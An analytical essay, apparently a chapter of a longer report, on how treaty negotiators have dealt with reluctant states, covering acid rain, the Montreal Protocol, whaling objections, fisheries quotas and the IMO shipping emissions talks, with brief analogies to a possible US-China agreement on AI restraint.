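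Britain's change of policy on acid rain shows how hard it is to separate a treaty's effect from other causes. Margaret Thatcher's government had resisted action for years but began to give way in the late 1980s. By then the Green Party was gaining support, the miners' strike was over, natural gas was arriving from the North Sea and the science had become clearer. Benveniste and colleagues conclude that the treaty's goal played at most a marginal part. In this case the laggard's limit seems to have risen mainly because of domestic events.

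The study is more convincing about these eight issues than about goals in general. It counts some vague texts as specific, such as a promise to "combat desertification". A precise number like 1.5°C might work differently, and so might goals on human rights or arms control.

Still, the findings are a reason not to treat ambitious language as strong evidence of commitment. A reluctant government can easily sign an ambitious goal if it doesn't have to act on it, so its signature is little evidence of how much it is willing to do. If the United States and China jointly declared that no one should build AI systems they can't control, that would not show how much either would slow its own laboratories to prevent it.

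## How negotiators have moved, paid or left out the laggard

The record of a single negotiation sometimes shows why a reluctant government changed its mind, which treaty statistics rarely do. Britain's long resistance to European rules on acid rain is one of the best-documented examples, because confidential government papers from the last weeks of the talks are now public.

### Britain and the Large Combustion Plant Directive

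In December 1983, the European Commission proposed that every member state cut sulphur dioxide from its large power stations and industrial plants by 60 percent from the 1980 level by 1995. The decision had to be unanimous, and Britain led the opposition. Coal generated about 80 percent of Britain's electricity, according to *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus 1991), and about 70 percent of its sulphur dioxide came down outside the country, so Britain would have paid for cuts that mostly helped others. In a Commons debate (Hansard 1988), a minister said the proposal would have meant fitting equipment to remove sulphur from chimney gases at perhaps nine more power stations. This would have cost more than £2 billion.

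In Hovi and Sprinz's short account, other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave in. Ramus describes a messier process, in which Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg also resisted at first and the Commission offered them temporary exemptions to isolate Britain. But Spain and Portugal joined the Community in January 1986. Both planned to burn more coal and were likely to side with Britain, so the Commission turned to persuading Britain itself. Successive governments chairing the talks gradually replaced the uniform cut with a separate target for each country, left new plants out of the totals and moved the final deadline to 2003.

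The poorer countries got generous terms. The final text from the Council of the European Communities (1988) allowed existing plants in Greece to emit 6 percent more than in 1980, those in Ireland 25 percent more and those in Portugal up to 135 percent more. Spain didn't have to cut emissions by 1993 and could build some new coal plants to looser standards.

By June 1988, Britain was the only state that couldn't accept the proposed sulphur targets for 1993 and 1998, according to Treasury papers in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Acid Rain* (1988). West Germany, chairing the talks, offered Britain easier targets for those years if it promised a 70 percent cut by 2003. The table compares the German opening bid, the cuts British officials expected to happen anyway, and the result the government announced, as recorded in Hansard's *Environment Council*. The figures are percentage cuts from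 the 1980 level.

| Deadline | Forecast under existing British policy | German opening bid | Agreed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 21–22 | 26 | 20 |
| 1998 | 39–41 | 46 | 40 |
| 2003 | 45–49 | 70 | 60 |

The first two targets required almost nothing beyond existing plans. A Labour MP pointed out in the Hansard debate that emissions had already fallen by 20 percent by 1986. But the 2003 target went 11 to 15 percentage points beyond the forecast, so the agreement did require some extra cuts from the laggard.

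The Treasury papers suggest several reasons why Britain moved. The environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, told colleagues that acid rain was doing more damage in Scotland, Wales and northern England than the government had thought. About 80 percent of the sulphur that fell on Britain came from British sources, so Britain would benefit from its own cuts. Officials estimated that even meeting Germany's demand in full would add only about half a percent to electricity prices. The government was also about to privatise the electricity industry, and Ridley argued that investors would pay less for it if they didn't know what pollution controls to expect.

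A veto might not have preserved the status quo either. Under a 1984 directive, governments already had to plan improvements to existing plants, and the Commission could have taken Britain to court for failing to do so. Ridley's department worried that such a case might be under way while the government was writing its prospectus for investors.

The Scottish secretary supported a deal, but an energy minister doubted that the extra cuts were worth their cost of about £1 billion, and the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, called Ridley's proposal "a complete nonsense". The papers do not make clear how the ministers settled the argument.

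This evidence complicates the claim that isolation forced Britain past its limit. Ridley was ready to accept 70 percent by 2003 if necessary, more than the 60 percent Britain eventually agreed to. Britain also won a safeguard clause that Treasury officials had considered essential, which let the Commission relax a country's targets if energy demand changed unexpectedly. The other governments reduced their demands while events at home raised what Britain would accept. Isolation probably helped, since ministers worried about it, but it was one pressure among several.

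The sulphur ceilings for all 12 countries add up to a 57 percent cut by 2003, close to the original 60 percent but eight years later and excluding new plants. Ramus cites a researcher's view that the directive did little more than record existing national plans, though Ramus thinks the prospect of a directive may have influenced those plans. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive amending Directive 88/609/EEC* (1998) reports that by 1993 most countries were emitting less than their ceilings allowed, some considerably less, which suggests the early targets were easy to meet.

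The laggard has no allies to compensate in talks between two rivals, so the timing of the British deal is more relevant. Other governments had an offer ready when Britain wanted certainty for its own reasons. A government that wanted stable rules before making a big investment in AI might also be open to a deal.

### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

Negotiators can also get a laggard to accept stricter terms by making it costly to stay out. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), a guide from the Pacific islands' environmental organisation, SPREP, explains that many treaties restrict members' trade with non-members that don't meet the treaty's requirements.

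The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs. China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs for their size and expected to need more as more people bought refrigerators.

UNEP's *Article 4*, the trade section of the protocol, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol coming into force. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members either. The article also provides for import bans on products that contain the chemicals.

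A country could avoid the restrictions without joining if the members found that it fully complied with the protocol's controls. UNEP also defines non-members broadly in the article's later paragraphs. If a country has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical, members must treat it as a non-member when they trade in that chemical. A government that joined the original protocol but refused controls on additional chemicals could therefore still face trade restrictions.

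The herring example shows how a trade threat differs from a side payment. C's favourite cut is 5 percent, and it will accept up to 10 percent, where its payoff is zero. If C would lose 4 points in trade by refusing, its limit rises to 14 percent, where its payoff is −4. A side payment of 4 points also raises the limit to 14 percent, but it leaves C as well off as before the talks, while the threat can leave it worse off. C then has a reason to look for other trading partners and to leave the agreement if the threat weakens.

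By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, according to the OECD, which called its use of trade restrictions novel. It is hard to say how many joined because of the restrictions. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists Brazil as joining in March 1990 and China in June 1991. Between those dates, members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, so China faced both the threat of trade restrictions and an offer of money. Governments were already discussing the fund when Brazil joined.

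The threat was credible partly because carrying it out could benefit the members. Import bans protected their companies from foreign competitors that were still free to make CFCs, and stopped production from moving abroad. The members also made most of the world's CFCs, so an outsider couldn't easily buy them elsewhere.

American controls on chip exports to China could work like the Montreal restrictions if China could get them lifted by accepting restraint on AI. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, it has a strong reason to make its own chips and none to slow down.

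### Treaties without the laggard

The 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur went ahead without Britain and the United States. Its main requirement, according to ECOLEX, a database of environmental law, was a 30 percent cut from 1980 levels by 1993, in either a country's emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. Britain had already announced that it was aiming for a 30 percent cut, but by the end of the 1990s. Its stated objection, in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1985), was that the protocol gave no credit for cuts before 1980. The figures in the answer imply that British emissions had fallen by about 24 percent in the 1970s.

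Britain, the laggard, mainly wanted a different starting year and a later deadline. The keener governments didn't need its signature, so they didn't weaken the protocol to suit it. Twenty-one countries signed, according to a list in Hansard (1985), and the protocol came into force in 1987.

The protocol probably changed little, and without Britain it couldn't solve the problem for countries downwind. In papers held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, officials estimated that Britain had been responsible for 12 or 13 percent of the acid deposits in Norway. They expected that share to reach 20 percent by 1990 because Scandinavia and West Germany were cutting their own emissions.

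Both outsiders eventually made large cuts. In 1986 Britain decided to clean up three power stations. It accepted the European directive in 1988 and signed a new sulphur protocol in 1994 that set a separate target for each country. The United States passed its own law in 1990 requiring deep cuts from power stations. Domestic politics explains much of what both countries did, so their cuts are weak evidence that going ahead without a laggard eventually gets it to follow.

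#### The Kyoto Protocol

The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the treaty could still come into force without it. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions, so the others could reach the threshold only if nearly all of the remaining large emitters joined.

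This made Russia, with about 17 percent, a pivotal party, so in dealing with one laggard, the protocol's supporters had given another more bargaining power. In 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that Russia would speed up its ratification. The protocol came into force in February 2005.

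The United States never joined. Its emissions kept rising until about 2007, then fell as power companies switched from coal to gas and the economy went into recession. China was a member but had no target because it was a developing country, and it overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

#### The Mine Ban Treaty

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines first tried to negotiate with everyone. In 1996, governments revised a treaty on conventional weapons by consensus. The revision restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them, much as Underdal's law would predict. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban separately.

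Russia and China refused to take part in these negotiations. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in 1997 but wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. More than 120 countries signed the treaty that December, and it came into force in 1999.

The Mine Ban Treaty could do a lot of good without the great powers because mines mostly injure people near where they were laid. A country that cleared its own fields and stopped laying mines made its people safer, whatever China did. It also gave up some military protection, but most members did not expect to need mines against a neighbour.

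Countries outside the treaty have behaved quite differently from one another. The Obama administration promised in 2014 not to use the mines outside Korea. The Trump administration dropped this policy in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in response to the threat from Russia, and the last of these withdrawals took effect in early 2026.

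These withdrawals are the part of the history most relevant to two rivals. The countries that left had accepted the ban for years, although Russia never had. Once they came to see Russia as a serious military threat, they were no longer willing to do without a weapon it was using. Leaving out the laggard may work for a long time and then fail quickly if the laggard becomes dangerous.

### Victor's case for small groups

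The political scientist David Victor used Underdal's research in 2006 to explain why climate diplomacy had achieved almost nothing, and a decade later he concluded that this explanation still held. He argued that negotiators had tried to get every country to accept binding targets, although the countries wanted very different things. Such talks, he argues, can end in a treaty weak enough for the least ambitious countries to accept, a stronger treaty that leaves out important countries, or deadlock, as at the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009.

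Victor recommends that smaller groups of countries work on parts of the problem they can manage, and that each government make promises that fit its own interests. A small group has fewer conflicting demands to satisfy, and its members can trade concessions more easily. Some groups had already made progress, for example on forests, soot and methane.

Tailored promises let a reluctant government contribute for its own reasons. China's leaders cared more about urban smog than about global warming, and India's cared more about a reliable electricity grid, but some policies could serve those goals and also limit warming. Under the Paris Agreement, countries write their own pledges and are supposed to renew them every five years. Victor compares this to postwar trade diplomacy, which began with simple agreements that suited each country and became more demanding over successive rounds.

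Victor also favours promises that aren't legally binding, at least at first. A government that is unsure what it can deliver will promise less if the promise is binding. Research on acid rain and North Sea pollution convinced Victor that governments would set harder goals if those goals weren't binding, and that regular high-level reviews could turn them into real plans.

This last claim conflicts with Benveniste and colleagues' finding that ambitious nonbinding goals rarely led to costly changes in policy. They may disagree partly because Victor's argument depends on reviews in which governments have to explain why they fell short, whereas Benveniste and colleagues were testing the effect of the goals. But given their finding, Victor still needs to show that governments did more than they would have done anyway, since a pledge that fits a government's interests perfectly may not change what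 it does.

A more basic objection is that a small group achieves little if the main source of the problem is outside it. Victor agrees, and criticises Kyoto for this reason. Victor argues for small groups of the countries that matter, which may be quite different from the keenest countries, and is scathing about the large "ambition coalition" at the Paris talks, whose members, in Victor's view, shared little except slogans.

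The United States and China are only two countries, so they can't make their group smaller, but they could still follow Victor's other advice by making different promises that suit each side and starting with something easy. Victor accepts that major cuts in emissions will eventually need a more integrated treaty. Building confidence gradually also takes years, which may be too slow for AI.

### When each method can work

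These histories suggest that easier terms can bring in a laggard when the others still gain from doing more than it does. West Germany's cuts reduced acid rain even though Britain cut less. In an AI race, a side that restrained itself more than its rival might fall behind, so it would have less reason to offer easier terms. Side payments of money or technology that help a rival accept restraint may also help it compete.

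Trade restrictions work only if members control something the laggard wants, will withhold it, and will restore it if the laggard complies. Going ahead without the laggard requires enough countries to benefit from their own restraint even if the laggard does nothing. Some restraints on frontier AI may meet this condition. A government might require safety tests because an accident in one of its own laboratories would hurt its own citizens first, just as a country can benefit from clearing its own minefields. But a government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead while the tests delayed its own work would be in a position more like Finland's or Poland's.

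These cases don't show how often any of the methods works, because they are well known largely for having ended in agreement, and failed attempts are easier to forget. When ministers later tried to revise the combustion plant directive, some governments wanted tighter rules for existing plants, and Britain, Greece and Spain resisted. A qualified majority would have been enough by then, but according to edie's *Council of Ministers talks on updating Large Combustion Plants Directive fail*, the ministers couldn't agree on even the Commission's more modest proposal. Finland's environment minister believed that Germany had deliberately blocked a deal by insisting on full coverage of existing plants, though an EC official said it would be wrong to blame any one delegation. The governments agreed on a revision in 2001, but the failed round suggests that an agreement can also collapse because a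 keen government refuses to settle for what the laggards will accept.

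## Majority votes with a right to object or opt out

Some treaties have an *objection procedure*, which lets a majority adopt a measure over a laggard's opposition but exempts any state that objects in time.

Suppose A and B outvote C in the herring fishery and adopt a 25 percent cut, but C objects and its fleet keeps fishing as before. C can no longer hold the others to its own limit, though they may want a smaller cut if C stays out. The procedure should therefore work best when the majority doesn't need the laggard to join.

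### How the whaling procedure works

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) makes its rules under a 1946 convention. In the text held by GovInfo, the US government's document archive, each member government has one vote. A simple majority decides most questions, but changing the Schedule, the part of the convention with catch limits, hunting seasons and protected species, requires three-quarters of those voting.

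The commission then notifies every government, and each has 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change binds them all. An objection delays the change for everyone by another 90 days, during which other governments can also object. The change then takes effect for every government that has not objected. An objector stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

In 1951, for example, Australia objected to a single subparagraph on sperm whales. According to a letter in the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, the other changes took effect on 18 November, but that subparagraph could not take effect until the extra period for objections ended on 20 February 1952.

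The second waiting period protects governments that would accept a limit only if their competitors did. Once one whaling nation opts out, a rival can match it by opting out too instead of holding back alone, so one objection can lead to several.

### The 1982 moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Twenty-four votes would have been enough. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Iceland voted against the moratorium but did not object to it.

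The table adds up catches from the IWC's *Total catches*, which gives the legal basis for each hunt. It leaves out subsistence hunting and counts each Antarctic season in the year it began. A reservation has the same effect as an objection, but a government makes it when joining the convention. The convention also lets governments issue special permits to hunt whales for scientific research.

| Years | Whales killed under objection or reservation | Whales killed under special permit |
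|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | 12,327 | 558 |
| 1988–1992 | 0 | 1,808 |
| 1993–2001 | 3,727 | 4,591 |
| 2002–2008 | 4,194 | 6,372 |

The objectors used their exemption heavily at first. The Soviet Union killed 3,028 minke whales in each of two Antarctic seasons and then stopped. Japan killed 5,519 whales under its objection, but withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to revoke Japanese access to American fishing grounds (Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*). For the next five years, nobody caught a whale under an objection.

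Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Its annual catch rose from 157 minkes that year to 647 in 2003. Before the moratorium, Norway had killed about 2,000 minkes a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and its largest catch since then, in 2014, was below 800. Norway sets its own quotas but still has to report its catches to the IWC, as Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) notes. Other governments can therefore watch an objector more easily than a state that has left the IWC. But Norway controls its own inspections, and in 2023 it stopped requiring electronic monitors on whaling boats.

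Iceland missed the deadline for objecting to the moratorium in the 1980s, but it later gained much the same right by leaving the IWC and rejoining with a reservation. It hunted under special permits until 1989, left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006, when its boats caught seven fin whales and one minke under the reservation. By 2009 the catch was 125 fin whales and 81 minkes.

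Japan turned to special permits after giving up its objection, and by 2019 it had killed 17,637 whales under them. Other members accused it of using the permits as cover for commercial whaling. In 2018 it proposed ending the moratorium but lost by 41 votes to 27, as Earth Island Institute's *IWC rejects Japan's push for commercial whaling* reports. It needed 51 of those 68 votes, because ending the moratorium took the same three-quarters majority that had made it hard to adopt. Japan left the IWC the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Leaving freed it from the moratorium but also ended its research hunts in the Antarctic.

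So the majority got a far more ambitious rule than the whaling nations would have accepted, but no whaling nation determined to continue had to stop for good. Whalers got around the ban more through special permits than through objections. From 1988 to 2008, they killed about 12,800 whales under special permits and 7,900 under objections and reservations.

The number of whales the moratorium saved is harder to estimate. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024, a little over 1,100 a year. The objectors alone killed about 6,200 in 1986. But the moratorium may not explain the whole decline, because demand for whale meat has also fallen. Japan was spending $46 million a year to support its whaling industry when it left the International Whaling Commission. American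 pressure, rather than the vote, ended Japan's objection. Most of the governments that voted for the ban had little or no whaling industry to close, so they lost nothing when Norway continued whaling.

### Reservations and trading partners

Other treaties combine majority voting with different ways out. The table compares what happens to a state that loses the vote.

| Treaty or body | Majority needed | What an outvoted state can do |
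|---|---|---|
| Whaling commission | Three-quarters | Object and ignore the change |
| Endangered species trade (CITES) | Two-thirds | Enter a reservation and trade in the species with other states that are not bound |
| North-west Atlantic fisheries, in 1995 | Simple majority | Object and set its own quota |
| South Pacific fisheries | Three-quarters, if consensus fails | Object on limited grounds, adopt an equivalent measure and face a review |
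| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Two-thirds, if consensus fails | Comply or leave the protocol |
| Air pollution from ships | Two-thirds | Object, although its ships may still have to comply in foreign ports |

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, gives governments 90 days after a vote to enter a reservation on a newly protected species. The other members then treat the reserving state as a non-member for trade in that species. It can ignore the ban, but members that have accepted the ban can't buy from it for commercial purposes. A reservation is therefore of little use to an exporter unless its customers have one too.

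Norway, Iceland and Japan all have reservations covering several whale species, so they can trade whale meat with each other. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, Norwegian whalers exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products this way over 15 years. Norway also tried repeatedly to have the ban lifted, so the reservation evidently did not give it everything it wanted.

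In the ivory trade, by contrast, opting out achieved little. When CITES members voted in 1989 to ban international trade in African elephant ivory, several southern African governments entered reservations, so the ban did not bind them legally. But they had almost nobody to sell to, because their customers accepted the ban, including Japan, then the largest market.

### Fishing quotas under objection

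Fishing is a harder test, because a fleet that objects can catch the fish that others leave. In early 1995, members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) set a catch limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut (turbot). They narrowly voted to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400, although Spanish and Portuguese boats had recently been taking most of the catch. The EU objected and gave itself a quota of about 18,600 tonnes. If every fleet had caught its full allowance, the total would have been about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50% above the agreed limit.

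Canada did not wait to find out, and in March its patrol vessels chased and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters just outside Canada's 200-mile zone. Spain sent naval vessels to protect its fleet. By mid-April the two sides had a deal that gave the Union a larger share than the vote had, but much less than it had claimed, and put an independent observer on every boat. Despite the objection procedure, the majority still depended on the least willing member, since Canada had little reason to restrain its own fishing if the European fleet took the fish. In an agreement between two rivals, any objection would create this problem.

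Enough objections can also release every member from a measure that a majority adopted. In NAFO this takes objections from a majority of members. In the present-day North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which has six members, it takes three. A single large objector can do nearly as much damage. Russia has objected for years to that commission's limits on redfish in the Irminger Sea, south-west of Iceland, and has set its own quota even when scientists advised no fishing.

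The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, whose convention came into force in 2012, has stricter rules on objections. A member may object only if a decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or other international law. The objecting member must explain its grounds and adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. A review panel then examines the objection and the alternative within weeks.

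Russia was the first to use this procedure, in 2013, after a decision on jack mackerel gave it no share of the catch. The panel agreed that this was discriminatory but did not accept that the quota Russia had set for itself was an equivalent measure. It proposed instead that Russian boats could fish if the other fleets seemed likely to leave part of the total uncaught. In 2018 a second panel found no unjustified discrimination in a decision that Ecuador had objected to. The review protects an objector from an unfair majority without letting it undermine the overall catch limit. But this depends on members accepting the panel's findings, and a government that refuses them can still leave.

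Such rules make the number of objections a poor measure of how well a procedure works. South Pacific members have objected only a few times, partly because they have to give good reasons. European governments repeatedly objected to NAFO quotas in the late 1980s, after Spain and Portugal joined the Community, and set much higher quotas for their own boats. Several cod and flatfish stocks collapsed soon afterwards, though overfishing in Canadian waters and colder seas also contributed. In whaling, only four of the 37 governments in the 1982 decision objected, and by 1988 none of the four was using its objection.

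There may also be few objections because the majority weakened its measures beforehand to avoid them, as with the 1974 North Sea herring limit. Whether objections undo a measure seems to depend more on how much of the harmful activity the objecting states control than on how many states object. Norway's minke whale catch is small relative to the north-east Atlantic stock of around 100,000, whereas the European Union's halibut quota alone would have accounted for two-thirds of the agreed total.

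### Montreal Protocol adjustments

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gives its members no right to object to one kind of decision. Members can *adjust* the size or timing of cuts in chemicals that the protocol already controls. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment becomes binding on every member, including any that voted against it.

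This let the rules change quickly. For developed countries, a 1990 adjustment replaced the original 50 percent cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 members moved the deadline up to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by about ten years.

Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments therefore gave up their veto over how fast to eliminate a chemical but kept it over which chemicals to include. That was probably easier to accept than a general promise to obey the majority, because each government knew which industries it was exposing.

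Members have also adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no member has yet had to obey one after voting against it. The possibility of a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to compromise, as it seems to in the EU's Council, but the adjustments may also have been acceptable to everyone by the time they passed. In either case, cheaper substitutes and aid to developing countries made agreement easier.

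Members of the Montreal Protocol can still withdraw with a year's notice once they have had obligations for four years. So a majority can bind a laggard that keeps its right to leave, if leaving would harm it enough. A country that left would face the protocol's trade restrictions, whereas Japan could leave the IWC and keep hunting whales in its own waters.

### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also lets outvoted governments object, but it counts silence as consent. Its older treaties required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment in writing. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea ever received enough acceptances. The newer procedure, called *tacit acceptance*, brings an amendment into force on a set date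 unless enough governments object.

The rules on air pollution from ships, in Annex VI of the MARPOL convention, have 108 parties. Two-thirds of those voting have to adopt an amendment. It then counts as accepted after at least ten months unless a third of the parties, or parties that together register at least half the world's shipping tonnage, object. Six months later it binds every party except the formal objectors, as the IMO explains. Under this method, called tacit acceptance, governments that do nothing count as accepting the amendment, and 36 would have to write in to stop it, or fewer if they had large fleets. Under the older method, called explicit acceptance, 72 governments would have to write in to bring the amendment into force, so those that did nothing would in effect count against it.

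An objection also protects a government less in shipping than in whaling. MARPOL's members must not give ships from countries outside a rule better treatment in their ports than ships from countries bound by it. If the United States objected to a fuel standard, an American ship could still have to meet it to unload in Rotterdam. And most American imports and exports travel on foreign ships, which an American objection would not exempt.

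This gave the United States a strong reason to prevent the IMO from adopting its Net-Zero Framework in the first place. The framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used by large ships, and charge ships that exceed the limits. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. The vote was well over the two-thirds majority that formal adoption would need, though *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, calls the support "less than impressive" because so many governments abstained.

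#### The vote to postpone

Governments met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework. A week earlier, the American secretaries of state and transportation warned that countries supporting it could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees or visa restrictions for ships' crews (The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy threaten IMO member states ahead of climate vote*).

At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to change the rule for bringing the framework into force, arguing that such a divisive measure needed explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that most governments that spoke, including Brazil, India and the EU states, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. China supported the framework but seemed to favour explicit acceptance. The draft's fixed dates were based on the quicker tacit procedure, so BIMCO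 thought that under explicit acceptance some requirements might have been out of date before they came into force, if they ever did.

The governments never voted on the acceptance procedure or the framework. Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and the motion, which needed only a simple majority, passed by 57 votes to 49. Another 21 governments abstained, and some that had backed the framework in April voted for the delay, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

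Those figures add up to 127 governments, but only the 108 parties to Annex VI could have voted on adoption, so at least 19 of the governments in the adjournment vote had no vote on the framework itself. An easier procedural vote, open to more governments, decided the matter. Even so, the supporters might well have lost a vote on adoption. If only the 49 opponents of delay had voted for the framework, 25 votes against would have defeated it.

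The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters also feared they could not win convincingly enough, since states with more than half of registered tonnage could object after the vote and overturn the decision. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of that tonnage, so a few governments with large fleets could come close to a veto.

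We can't say how many governments changed sides because of the American threats, since some had doubts about the cost of clean fuels or about using a pollution treaty to raise money. But with these threats, a powerful laggard put pressure on governments that supported restraint, whereas the keen majority behind the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to put pressure on those that refused it.

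#### What happened in 2026

The framework survived two rounds of talks in 2026. In the spring, the United States said it would be an "honest broker" on any plan without a carbon tax, and with Russia's support it again asked for explicit acceptance (ENGINE's *MEPC 84 ambition vs realism clash deepens net zero divide*). In September, the framework remained largely intact despite attempts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

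The supporters still did not get a vote. A working group ended in late November without an agreed text, although most governments that spoke had backed the original design, including its two levels of emission targets and its central fund (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). The IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the adjourned session, but on the first morning of the main meeting it reassigned that day to ordinary business (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)). The head of the US Federal Maritime Commission reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026)).

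The meeting ended with a three-page outline for a new text. It would replace the two levels of targets with one that splits into two at a date still to be settled. It also includes a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let shipping companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that a company might then earn a return on the money it spent to make up for missing its target. The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

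The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports the argument that a divisive vote could make later work harder, because governments still had to write guidelines and set up systems for checking fuels. That concern is reasonable, since national authorities would have to enforce the rule, but it also means that the IMO was acting as if it needed consensus when its rules allowed a majority vote.

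The result so far resembles what Underdal's law would predict, even though no party had a veto. The outline is weaker than the framework that most parties still preferred. It is stronger than the voluntary reward scheme the United States proposed, because it keeps emission targets that ships would have to meet. Pacific island states had already compromised once, since they originally wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions.

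Japan could do little to stop the whaling moratorium, and its objection protected it only until the United States threatened its fishing rights. Objecting would not have protected US trade from the shipping rules, but the United States could threaten the countries that were about to outvote it. A majority rule therefore lets the majority go further than a laggard wants only if the laggard can't punish countries for how they vote. Governments are due to negotiate the new shipping text in April 2027, and Carbon Brief reports that even the weaker version is not guaranteed to get the votes it needs.

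## Unequal duties in place of one limit for all

A treaty can also go beyond its least willing member's limit without outvoting anyone, if its members can accept different numbers. In the herring example, C's limit of 10 percent held A and B to 10 percent because the three states were negotiating a single cut. With separate numbers, C could promise 10 percent, B 15 and A 25. If the three fleets are equal in size, the total catch would then fall by about 17 percent.

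Terms like these are called *differentiated obligations*, meaning that parties to one agreement have different duties, deadlines or limits. C can still veto the deal, and A may refuse to cut 25 percent while C cuts only 10. The deal works only if A and B prefer it both to a common 10 percent cut and to going ahead without C.

*Taking Account of National Circumstances* (Biniaz, 2017) describes several ways negotiators differentiate countries' duties, for reasons that range from fairness to bargaining leverage. The table applies the main methods to the herring fishery. The figures are percentage cuts, and the last column shows what happens if C becomes more reluctant.

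| Terms | A | B | C | If C's limit falls from 10 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut for all | 10 | 10 | 10 | All three drop to 5 |
| Different levels | 25 | 15 | 10 | Only C's cut has to change |
| Different deadlines | 20 now | 20 now | 20 in ten years | C may ask for a longer delay |
| Payment for compliance | 20 | 20 | 20, with help from A and B | A and B have to pay more |
| Fixed ratio of 3:2:1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | The cuts drop to 15, 10 and 5 |

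A fixed ratio gets larger cuts from A and B than a common cut does, but it still ties their cuts to C's. Each unit that C refuses to cut lowers A's required cut by three units. Setting a separate level for each party removes that tie, unless A and B treat C's retreat as a reason to renegotiate.

### Later deadlines and a fund in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries the same goal as other countries but more time to reach it. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay its cuts in CFCs by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person. It could not go above that level during the delay.

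*The Montreal Protocol* (2013), a summary of the schedules, lists different CFC deadlines for developed and developing countries. Developed countries had to freeze their use in 1989, cut it by 75 percent in 1994 and stop in 1996, except for essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and stop in 2010.

Suppose that developing countries would have accepted no schedule faster than their own, and that their schedule had applied to everyone. A developed country that stayed at its 1986 level until each cut took effect could then have used about 17 years' worth of CFCs after July 1989, instead of the 5 years' worth its actual schedule allowed. The unequal schedules therefore produced far more total restraint than a uniform rule at the slower pace would have.

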